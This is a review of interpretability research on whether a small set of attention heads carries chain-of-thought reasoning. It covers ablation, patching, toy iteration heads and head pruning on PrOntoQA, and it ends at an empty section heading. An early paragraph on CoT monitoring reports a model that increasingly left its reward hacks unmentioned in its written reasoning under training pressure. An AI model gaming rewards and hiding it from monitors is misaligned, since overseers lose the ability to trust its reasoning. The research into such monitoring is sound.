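# Do a few attention heads carry chain-of-thought reasoning in language models, and how far does the evidence generalise?

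## Attention heads, chain-of-thought and what it means for heads to carry reasoning

Chain-of-thought (CoT) is text in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Models solve many arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles more reliably when they write these steps than when they answer immediately. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that work in parallel to copy information from earlier words to the current one. A model with a few billion parameters has hundreds of heads, sometimes more than a thousand. Researchers have asked whether a small number of these heads perform the computation that produces the written steps, or whether that computation is spread across much of the network.

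Published findings are mixed. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) sorted heads by the kind of reasoning each takes part in and reported that specialised heads are sparse and that this pattern recurs across model families. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied a simpler task with no written steps, labelling sentences after a few labelled examples, and found that about ninety heads share one stage of the task. No head directly added more than 0.2 nats (a unit of log-probability) to the right label, so a margin of 1.3 nats required contributions from at least seven heads.

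The question matters for monitoring. Developers who want to catch a model cutting corners can read its CoT or examine its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites recent reports that activations yield more signal than the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, could predict the final answer far earlier in the CoT than a monitor reading the text, especially on easy questions that mostly need recall. This advantage may depend on the model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed the same protocol as closely as resources allowed on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the CoT, its probe correctly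 predicted the final answer letter 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent for always guessing the most common letter.

Training can also make the text less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that applied training pressure to the model's written thoughts. During the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) that the model left unmentioned in those thoughts rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If a few heads carried the reasoning, the designer of an activation monitor would at least know which heads to monitor.

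*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) identifies heads whose activations distinguish different styles of reasoning step, and uses them to steer the model. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) intervenes on attention to improve logical CoT. Such edits stay precise only if the chosen heads perform most of the relevant computation and little else. Explanation depends on the same condition, since a person can check an explanation that names five heads much more easily than one that names nine hundred.

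### Ways of eliciting chain-of-thought

The oldest method in common use, few-shot CoT, is to show the model worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates it with a problem about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The example in a direct-answer prompt gives only the result, 11. The example in a CoT prompt explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then receives a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. It answers 27 after the direct example, but after the worked example it writes out the subtraction and the addition and answers 9.

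Few-shot CoT requires somebody to write examples for each kind of task, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that placing the phrase "Let's think step by step" before the answer improves performance on arithmetic, symbolic and logical tasks without any examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such explicit requests for reasoning later replaced the worked examples.

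Other prompts constrain the form of the steps. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, add light symbolic notation to the few-shot examples so that every inference step follows the same pattern. This format clearly outperformed ordinary CoT on three of four logic benchmarks. The consistent format also helps researchers study heads, because a given kind of step recurs at a predictable place in the text.

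Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning or on another model's reasoning traces, to write long chains of thought without being prompted to. In many current products, the user only sets how much the model thinks. For example, Google Cloud's documentation lists thinking levels from minimal to high for its Gemini 3 models.

These differences affect any claim about heads. A head that copies the layout of worked examples may matter a great deal in a few-shot prompt, which encourages the model to imitate them, but have no role when the prompt contains no examples.

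### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. With the normalisation steps left out, the stream at position $i$ after all $L$ layers is

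$$x_i^{\text{final}} = e_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's starting vector, $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP block, described below. A final matrix converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

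Each head has four matrices of its own. At every position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ from the residual stream as it stands at that layer. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one (an operation named softmax), and uses the weights to mix the values. The output matrix $W_O$ then puts the mixture into a form that it can add to the stream:

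$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A head's queries and keys determine where it copies from, and its values and output matrix determine what it copies. For example, if the model has written "5 + 6 =" and has to produce the next token, a head whose query at the equals sign matches the keys of number tokens would copy some information about the 5 and the 6 to that position.

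Once the two numbers have been copied to one place, they still have to be added to get 11. The obvious candidates for this step are the MLP blocks in each layer, which process every position separately. Elhage and colleagues say that these blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that studying attention heads alone leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained.

CoT gives attention heads intermediate results to copy. In a direct answer, the model has to compute the product of 2 and 3 in the residual stream, during one pass through the layers, before it writes anything. Once the model has written "6", the number is a token with its own position, and a head can copy it just as it copies the 5 from the question.

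Head counts vary widely between models. GPT-2 small, the usual test subject for this kind of work, has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), while Qwen3-4B has 1,152 (36 layers of 32). In Qwen3-4B, the 32 heads in each layer share only 8 sets of keys and values, so altering one set of keys affects four heads. The label L10H3 conventionally means head 3 in layer 10.

The best-known type is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. This requires two heads. One, in the earlier layer, copies into each position information about the preceding token. The induction head, in the later layer, uses that information as its key, so a query for the current token matches the position just after the earlier occurrence. The question in Roger's problem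 contains "tennis balls", so when the model's answer reaches "2 cans of 3 tennis", an induction head would attend to "balls" in the question and raise its logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing. The mechanism works even on repeated strings of random tokens, so ordinary word association can't explain it.

Larger models have looser versions of induction heads. The ninety heads that Gao and Gao describe are in effect induction heads that match the class of a sentence instead of an exact token. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, but finds that the two are correlated. Function-vector heads carry a compact description of the task that the examples demonstrate. A CoT often repeats names and numbers from the question, so induction heads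 should be active in nearly all of it. Experimenters who find an important head therefore have to check whether it does more than copy.

### Ablation and activation patching

Because the outputs of attention heads are added together, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution by setting its output to zero, which is called zero-ablation, and then run the rest of the model. Suppose head L10H3 copies the 6 to the equals sign in "5 + 6 =". If the logit of 11 falls sharply when the head is ablated, the head mattered in that run.

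Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Zero-ablation also gave them noisy results. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, zero-ablation necessarily takes a network outside its normal range. Mean-ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. For L10H3, those prompts might be several hundred other sums. The average preserves what the sums have in common, such as the fact that the head is passing on a number, but removes the particular number, 6. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes.

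Activation patching uses two runs. The clean prompt is Roger's problem, and the corrupted prompt gives him 4 cans, so that its text ends "5 + 12 =" and the correct continuation is 17 instead of 11. (This assumes that the model treats each number as one token, which not all models do.) The experimenter saves the output of L10H3 from the clean run, inserts it at the same position in the corrupted run, and measures how far the logits move from 17 towards 11. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising, and it tests whether the patched output is enough to restore the clean behaviour. The opposite, noising, inserts the corrupted output into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the original output.

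A patch can only reveal heads that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Changing the number of cans, for example, will reveal heads that handle the 6. Heads that detect an addition in the text do the same thing in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, however much the model depends on them. Ablation, by contrast, is too broad, because it removes everything the head was contributing at that point, whatever its purpose.

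CoT adds another difficulty. The natural comparison is between a run with written steps and a direct-answer run, but the two texts differ in length, so the experimenter has to decide which positions in one match which in the other. Gao and Gao avoid this in their labelling task by using pairs of prompts that are identical token for token except in one span. The reward-lens library cuts the longer run to the length of the shorter one.

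### Four meanings of "carry"

If a probe can identify what kind of step the model is taking from a head's output, the output contains that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires interventions. Even with that evidence, the claim that a few heads carry the reasoning can mean four different things.

Saying that heads carry reasoning can mean that they are necessary, so removing them destroys the behaviour. It can also mean that they are restoring heads, meaning that patching their outputs into a run that lacks the behaviour brings it back while the rest of the network still works. A third meaning is that they form a self-contained set, which preserves the behaviour when all other heads are removed. A fourth is that they are dedicated, serving only reasoning.

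Researchers usually give the self-contained test a score. *Failure by Interference* (2025) uses this one:

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{corrupt}}}{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

$S$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct token, and is computed with only the chosen components intact, in the corrupted run, and in the full model. The resulting score is 1 if the chosen set does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted run. The chosen set in that work always included every MLP block, as is common. In such studies, calling a set of heads "self-contained" means that it works without the other heads while the rest of the model stays intact.

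A toy network shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose four heads act at the equals sign of "5 + 6 =". Head F fetches the first number and head S fetches the second. Head B is a backup that fetches the second number only when S writes nothing. Head N signals that a number should come next, and without that signal the model writes a word. An MLP block adds the two numbers it receives. The corrupted prompt is again "5 + 12 =", and removal means zero-ablation.

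| Set of heads | Necessary? | Restoring? | Self-contained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | No: B fetches the 6 | Yes: 17 becomes 11 | No: F and N are missing |
| F | Yes: the 5 is missing | No: both runs contain the 5 | No: nothing fetches the 6 |
| F, N and S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F, N and B | Yes | No: S still supplies the 12 | Yes: B replaces S |

Patching heads one at a time would identify only S, while removing them one at a time would identify F and N but miss S. The last row is the most awkward because F, N and B pass the self-contained test even though B does nothing when the network runs normally. Whether S counts as necessary also depends on how the experimenter removes it. If the experimenter replaces its output with the corrupted output instead of zero, S passes on the 12, B stays inactive, and the answer becomes 17, so S counts as necessary.

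A claim about a few heads also needs some evidence that the set is small, because the full set of a model's heads trivially passes the first three tests. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set.

Researchers have found something close to the toy case in a real model. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right next word after "Mary and John went to the shop. John handed a drink to" is "Mary". They identified 26 heads, in seven groups, that perform most of the task when the other heads are mean-ablated. They left the MLP blocks intact, and found that the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) used the same model and task but swapped head outputs between prompts,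 at the last token only, and looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient to reach a score of 0.9. Three heads were enough, and no pair scored above 0.466. All three belong to a group that steers later heads away from the repeated name. Those later heads still run during the swap and respond to the new signal, so the swapped set doesn't need to include them, whereas a self-contained set does. Both counts are correct, but they come from different tests, so quoting either as the number of heads that do the task is incomplete without saying what was tested.

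Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think this kind of slippage is common. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They also hold a stricter view of necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda. They take it to concern what would have happened on one particular input, which an average drop over many prompts does not establish. Most work on heads uses the weaker sense, so "necessary" should usually be read as "necessary on average, for the prompts tested".

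None of the first three tests shows that heads are dedicated to CoT. In the toy network, F might fetch numbers from any text, including a phone number that the user wants repeated. In a real model, Wang and colleagues found that induction heads, which are best known for copying, helped to signal that a name had occurred twice. To support a claim of dedication, an experimenter has to remove the heads, measure direct-answer arithmetic, plain copying and ordinary text prediction alongside CoT, and compare the damage with a baseline. Gao and Gao use random heads from the same layers as the baseline for each named set. Removing six heads with an identified role in their circuit harmed the model no more than removing six random ones.

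## Small transformers trained from scratch: a head that performs each step

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) chose tasks with a known step-by-step solution and designed on paper a way for a two-layer transformer to perform one step per written token. They then trained small transformers from scratch, and these often learned the same design. The design gave them a specific procedure to look for, whereas an experimenter who finds an important head in a pretrained language model has to work out what it does without knowing in advance which procedure the heads follow.

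### Tasks and training

The tasks are iterative, meaning that a running state changes by the same rule each time a new input comes in:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state after that step, and $F$ is the rule. In the copying task, the inputs are bits and $F$ returns the new bit. The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0, and $F$ adds the new bit to it, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The third task uses the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Its rule multiplies the state by the input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 11, so the result depends on the order of the inputs, unlike in the parity task.

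A transformer has difficulty answering such a question directly when the input is long. Each layer can combine information across positions only once, so the model needs either roughly one layer per step or a way to compute the final state from all the inputs together. Writing out each state removes the need for either.

Each training sequence consisted of a token for the task, the inputs, an end-of-input marker, the correct states in order, and a final token. The training data therefore specified the content and format of every intermediate step. Cabannes and colleagues gave the model two layers with one head each, a residual stream of 128 numbers per position, and learned vectors that encode each token's position. They generated 1,024 random inputs for every length from 1 to 32 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

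### Parity on a four-bit string

Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1. The bits occupy positions 1 to 4, the end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the model writes the four states at positions 6 to 9.

| Step | Current position and previous state | First head attends to | First MLP block computes | Second head fetches | Second MLP block computes | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (the marker, which counts as 0) | 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | bit 1, a 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
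| 2 | 6 (state 1) | 5 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | bit 2, a 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 (state 1) | 5 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | bit 3, a 1 | 1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 (state 0) | 5 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | bit 4, a 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The last state is 1, which is correct because the string contains three 1s.

The first layer computes which bit to process next. Its head always attends to the end-of-input marker and copies the marker's position. The current position is already in the residual stream, so the first MLP block can subtract one position from the other. The second layer's head uses the result as its query to attend to the bit at that position, and copies it. The previous state is the token the model has just written, so it is already in the residual stream at the current position and no head has to fetch it. The second MLP block then applies the rule.

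Both heads only move information, and an MLP block does the parity arithmetic. The name "iteration head" is a little misleading, since Cabannes and colleagues use it for the whole pattern of weights, across both layers, that retrieves the next input and the previous state.

The first layer is needed because the strings vary in length. If every string had four bits, the required bit would always be four positions behind the current token, and one head could learn that fixed distance. Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) studied this simpler case in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* and found that one layer with one head was enough. With varying lengths, Cabannes and colleagues found that two layers clearly outperformed one on the remainder-by-11 task, and that two layers did clearly better with written steps than without them.

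### Evidence that the trained models use this mechanism

The attention maps match the design closely. On parity strings of 29 bits, the first head attended to the marker at position 30 throughout the written steps, while the second head moved along the input one bit at a time. For strings of a given length, the pattern hardly changed with the bit values.

Cabannes and colleagues also intervened on the attention, leaving the MLP blocks in place. Accuracy stayed perfect when they kept only the routes in the design and set all other attention to zero. It fell almost to chance when they removed either the first head's attention to the marker or the second head's attention to the required bit. These routes are therefore necessary, and the model can do the task without any other attention.

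Cabannes and colleagues also tested the role of the second MLP block. Copying and parity require the same retrieval and differ only in the rule. They trained a model on copying, then retrained only its second MLP block on parity, and the model reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. In other settings, they found the rule spread across that block, the second head's value and output matrices, and the final matrix that produces the logits.

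Cabannes and colleagues compared many models by counting how often the attention weight on the expected token exceeded 0.5, a measure they call peakiness. The first head almost always learned to find the marker. The second head varied more, especially in models with a narrow residual stream, where the position subtraction is hard to learn. Some of these models worked around this difficulty by using the first layer to copy each bit into the next position while reading the input. Every position then held two bits, so the second head had to locate only every other position. The team ran each combination of width and maximum length only once, so the measurements give a rough idea of how often such variants appear.

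Parity allows other solutions too. A one-layer model learned to write correct parity steps, although it had too few layers for the two-layer mechanism. On strings of up to 32 bits, with a residual stream of only 32 numbers, models that answered parity directly did better than models that wrote steps. Adding up all the bits at once was apparently easier than the subtraction.

The main model has only two heads and the design uses both, so these results don't show whether a *few* heads out of many are enough. The nearest thing to a test is a model with three layers and two heads per layer. Its attention maps contained a similar mechanism, but with the work shared across heads and layers. This is only one set of maps, without an ablation, but it suggests that training doesn't strongly tend to concentrate the work in as few heads as possible.

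### When the heads appear, and transfer between tasks

For the transfer experiment, Cabannes and colleagues shortened the inputs to at most 16 tokens and averaged over 100 runs. Models trained only on parity took about 1,000 epochs to solve it. Models trained first on the remainder-by-11 task had formed the iteration head by epoch 200 and, after switching to parity at that point, solved it in fewer than 30 more epochs. The peakiness of the second head's attention showed that these models were reusing the iteration head.

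Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn because it has so many solutions, which pull the weights in different directions during training. A rule that depends on the order of the inputs excludes many of these solutions. They see the result as a small-scale illustration of why adding code or mathematics to a training set might improve reasoning elsewhere. However, their two tasks share a layout as well as a logical form. The next input is always one position further on, so the same retrieval is correct in both, and the experiment doesn't test what would happen if the second task were arranged differently.

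*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain mathematically how such a head forms. It studies a harder version of parity in which only $k$ secret bits out of $n$ count, and the model has to discover which. It proves that a simplified one-layer transformer with limited memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $k$ if it answers directly, but almost linearly with $n$ if it writes out the steps. When $k$ is more than 1, no single bit is correlated with the final answer. Written steps help because each new state depends on the previous state and only one secret bit, so that bit stands out. The MLP block picks up this correlation first, which gives the head a signal to attend to the right bit, and the MLP block then learns the exact rule. In experiments with 100 bits, a model with one layer and one head learned the task with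 steps for every $k$ tested between 20 and 100. Without steps, it failed to learn the task within the allowed number of examples once $k$ reached 4.

Forner and colleagues derived much the same order of events from equations for their own model. At first the head spreads its attention evenly and the MLP block learns a blend of all the possible rules. Later the head settles on the correct input, and the MLP block quickly learns the rules properly. They also explain why accuracy on the final answer can jump even though learning is gradual. If there are $N$ possible states and the model gets each step right with probability $\rho$, the chance of a correct final state after $L$ steps is approximately

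$$P \approx \frac{N-1}{N}\left(\frac{N\rho - 1}{N-1}\right)^{L} + \frac{1}{N}$$

For parity, $N$ is 2. On a 16-bit string, a model with 90 per cent accuracy at each step gets the final answer right about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, this rises to 86 per cent. Accuracy should improve earlier on shorter strings, and Cabannes and colleagues did see their models learn short strings first. Forner and colleagues fixed several parts of their network by hand to make the equations solvable, and they say the network does not represent a standard transformer.

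### From toy sequences to pretrained language models

Cabannes and colleagues showed that ordinary next-token training can produce attention heads that retrieve what each written step needs, and that a model can depend on those heads completely. They did not test a pretrained language model, so their claim that larger models are likely to develop "inner circuits" for multistep reasoning is an extrapolation. There are good reasons to doubt how far it applies, because in the toy tasks the rule never changes, each input is one token, and the next input is always in the next position. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the first step is a multiplication and the second an addition. The model has to work out from the English which numbers to use and in what order, and subtracting positions would not help it do this.

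Even in small models, MLP blocks sometimes appear to matter more than heads. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-like models on a related task and patched their components. Late MLP blocks had large effects and heads had little, although some heads did carry the next input to the position of the previous state.

In a limited check on pretrained models, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B school mathematics problems followed by either a full worked solution or the answer alone, and measured how concentrated each head's attention was. Attention was more concentrated with the worked solutions than with the answers alone. With the same solutions, it was more concentrated still in Qwen2-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematics. These results fit the idea that each written step depends on only a few earlier tokens.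 But the measure doesn't record which tokens a head attends to, and they did not ablate any heads, so these results can't show whether any head is an iteration head.

The closest check so far is *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They scattered short records, each giving a score for a city, through essays of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count the records. When the models use CoT, they list the records one by one, which makes counting an iterative task in natural text. Just before each new item in the list, some heads attend mainly to the next record in the essay. In Qwen, Shan and colleagues selected the 128 of 1,152 heads that did this most. In Gemma, they selected the top 6 of the 56 heads that can attend to the whole text. They then ablated these heads from a chosen point in the list onwards and compared the damage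 with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

| Model and ablated heads | Increase in failures on the next item (percentage points) | Increase in failures on the final count (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected heads | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, random heads | 10 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, selected heads | 80 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, random heads | 6.7 | 56.7 |

The next-item figures are more informative than the final-answer figures because a long count fails if any step fails, so ablating random heads also considerably damages the final answer. Each figure is based on ten essays per model.

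Shan and colleagues also looked for something like the running state. In lists without numbers, they copied the residual-stream vectors from one item onto the item before it. If those vectors encode the model's place in the list, the model should then skip an item. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when each item received its own vectors back. After nearly every skip, the models continued from the new position.

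This is good evidence that pretrained models have heads that retrieve the next item at each written step, as the second head does in the toy model. They must find that item differently, because the records are at random places in an essay. The vectors that Shan and colleagues moved also contained the content of the record, so the models may have been continuing from a particular city instead of from a number. Shan and colleagues leave the circuit that updates the count to future work. The selected heads make up about a ninth of those in Qwen, which is more than a few. Counting also still applies the same rule at every step.

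## Llama-2 7B on invented categories: overlapping heads and parallel routes

Unlike counting, most reasoning requires choosing what to do next at each step. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a task with several kinds of step in Llama-2 7B, a pretrained model with 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). They described it as, to their knowledge, the first mechanistic investigation of CoT in a large language model. The groups of heads used for different kinds of step overlapped heavily, and several heads often wrote the same answer at once.

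### PrOntoQA and the ten subtasks

The problems come from PrOntoQA, a dataset that Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. To generate each problem, a program creates a chain of three to ten categories, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, and attaches properties to some of them. It then places a named individual in one category and moves up the chain, applying the same rule each time: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Finally, it turns the chain into simple sentences and adds irrelevant ones, so that a model can't guess the answer from superficial cues. The sentences follow a fixed grammar, so another program can convert a model's written steps back into logic and check each one.

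The statements can be true, false ("All mammals are cats") or about invented categories such as "wumpus". Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, did much better with true statements, apparently because it could skip steps by using facts learned in training. Dutta and colleagues chose invented categories to prevent this. The model has to get every relation from the prompt, so it should rely mostly on its attention heads and less on the MLP blocks, where models tend to store facts.

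In their main example, the question states "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus" and asks whether Max is bright. Llama-2 first restates that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and infers that Max is a tumpus. It then restates that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is bright. Dutta and colleagues split each of these five sentences in two, which gives ten subtasks of three types. In a decision subtask, the model chooses how a sentence begins. In a copying subtask, it completes a statement from the question. In an induction subtask, it combines two statements into a new one. (This use of "induction" is separate from the induction heads described earlier, although Dutta and colleagues suspect that similar heads are involved.)

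All ten words already appear in the prompt, so the model only has to choose and retrieve the right one, not produce a new one as it would when adding 5 and 6 to get 11. The two induction subtasks also differ in difficulty. When the statement in question is true, the last word of the chain, "bright", is also the last word of the question. Dutta and colleagues therefore treat subtask 5, where the model infers that Max is a tumpus, as the real inference.

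The prompt began with six solved problems, in which the statements were shuffled and two irrelevant ones added. Even with these examples, Llama-2 got every step and the final verdict right in only 35.9 per cent of the problems with invented categories, compared with 52.5 per cent of those with false statements about real ones.

### Scoring the heads and removing them

Dutta and colleagues scored every head for each type of subtask. For copying, the score is how strongly the head attends to the word the model has to copy. For decisions, they removed all the heads' outputs at the last position, restored one head, and measured how far the probability of the right word recovered.

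The induction score turned out to be the most useful. It uses text of the form "A is B. B is C. A is", where the right continuation is C. With Max, this would be "Max is lempus. Lempus is tumpus. Max is". The experimenters chose one earlier position at a time, either of the two Bs or the C, and replaced the outputs of all heads there. They measured how far this moved the model's next-token probabilities from their original values, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one head and measured the distance again. The score averages the proportional recovery over the three positions:

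$$\mu(h) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l \in \{B_1,\, B_2,\, C\}} \frac{D^{\,l}_{\text{ref}} - D^{\,l}_{\text{patched}}}{D^{\,l}_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance with every head replaced, and $D_{\text{patched}}$ is the distance after restoring head $h$. For example, if restoring one head reduces the distance from 2 to 1.4 at all three positions, that head scores 0.3.

The score doesn't measure how much each head contributes. Most heads scored very close to 0.31, and restoring each of hundreds of heads cannot undo a different third of the damage. Dutta and colleagues found that a head's distance from the average score predicted the effect of removing it better than the score itself did. They therefore removed the heads nearest the average and kept those with unusually high or low scores. They argue that both extremes indicate a strong contribution. This makes sense for high scores,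 but a low score means that restoring the head undid little of the damage, and their explanation of why such heads matter is less convincing.

They removed heads by mean-ablation because zero-ablation had disrupted the model too much. The averages came from PrOntoQA problems with false statements about real categories, such as "Vertebrates are carnivores", with activations stored separately for each subtask. These problems have the same layout as the problems about invented categories, so the averages may preserve information that all prompts share at a given step, such as the fact that a category name comes next. A head that supplies only this kind of information would look dispensable.

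Dutta and colleagues don't state at which positions they removed the heads in the main test. Their notation implies that they removed them only at the last position, where the model predicts the next word. If so, a "removed" head still worked normally throughout the examples, the question and the steps already written. The test would then not match the induction score, which measures what a head does at those earlier positions.

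They tested each subtask separately, and the step-by-step prompts they print contain all the correct earlier steps, so a pruned model never had to build on its own mistakes. At subtask 5, for instance, the model already has the first two sentences and the words "Max is", and only has to continue with "tumpus".

The results below are for the heads chosen by induction score. Relative accuracy is the pruned model's number of correct predictions divided by the full model's.

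| Subtask | Next word | Type | Heads removed | Heads kept | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Max | Decision | 475 | 549 (54%) | 1.00 |
| 1 | lempus | Copying | 554 | 470 (46%) | 0.93 |
| 2 | Lempuses | Decision | 617 | 407 (40%) | 0.96 |
| 3 | tumpuses | Copying | 617 | 407 (40%) | 1.00 |
| 4 | Max | Decision | 554 | 470 (46%) | 0.99 |
| 5 | tumpus | Induction | 475 | 549 (54%) | 0.93 |
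| 6 | Tumpuses | Decision | 475 | 549 (54%) | 0.94 |
| 7 | bright | Copying | 617 | 407 (40%) | 0.88 |
| 8 | Max | Decision | 617 | 407 (40%) | 0.95 |
| 9 | bright | Induction | 663 | 361 (35%) | 0.91 |

Subtasks 0 and 5 were the most sensitive to pruning. At subtask 0 the model has little information about which statement to begin with, whereas at later decisions it can select a statement about the category it has just written. Subtask 9 tolerated the most pruning, which fits with its answer often being available in the question.

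These accuracies look high partly because each one covers a single word. If errors at the ten subtasks were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 0.59, the product of the figures in the last column. A model pruned this way would then complete roughly three fifths of the chains that the full model completes, even if it could use a different set of heads at each step. Dutta and colleagues do not report a test in which one pruned model writes a whole chain.

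### Whether 35 to 54 per cent is sparse

Keeping between 361 and 549 heads is a substantial reduction, but the result is hard to call sparse. Language models can lose many of their heads and still perform well on many kinds of task. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, removed about 70 per cent of the 4,608 heads in the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B and found little change in average accuracy on 14 question-answering and commonsense tasks. The PrOntoQA steps need a larger share of the heads than those tasks do, although the models and methods differ.

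Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*, which tested Llama-2 7B itself. They switched off about 44 per cent of its heads, choosing those with the smallest outputs for each token. The model's average score on four benchmarks fell only from 48.73 to 47.48, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about a quarter, from 13.95 to 10.38. Nearly half the heads in this model can therefore be removed with little average loss, even when they are chosen without a score designed to identify reasoning, though the loss in mathematics is larger.

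Dutta and colleagues don't report a baseline of randomly chosen heads, which would have shown how much the induction score adds. Such baselines can vary considerably even between closely related models. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), ablating random heads reduced average accuracy on tasks taught by examples from 75.13 to 48.15 per cent in Llama-2 7B, but only from 74.79 to 73.49 per cent in Llama-2 13B. Without a baseline for the PrOntoQA test, we can't tell whether a relative accuracy of 0.93 is impressive.

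The heads that Dutta and colleagues kept may not be the only ones that would work. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to each head in four Llama 3 models and trained the gates to preserve performance, with slight pressure to close. About 53 per cent of heads stayed open and helped on mathematical reasoning, compared with 26 per cent on syntax and 27 per cent on commonsense questions. But when they repeated the procedure from ten random starting points, the heads that helped were often different. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 75 per cent of heads helped with mathematics in at least one run, but only 25.3 per cent did so in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

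The PrOntoQA result is best read as an upper limit on the number of heads needed. With the MLP blocks intact, Llama-2 7B can usually write the next word of a supplied chain with about half of its heads or fewer. Later work on the same kind of problem, using a different test, reports much smaller sets of heads.

### Overlapping heads

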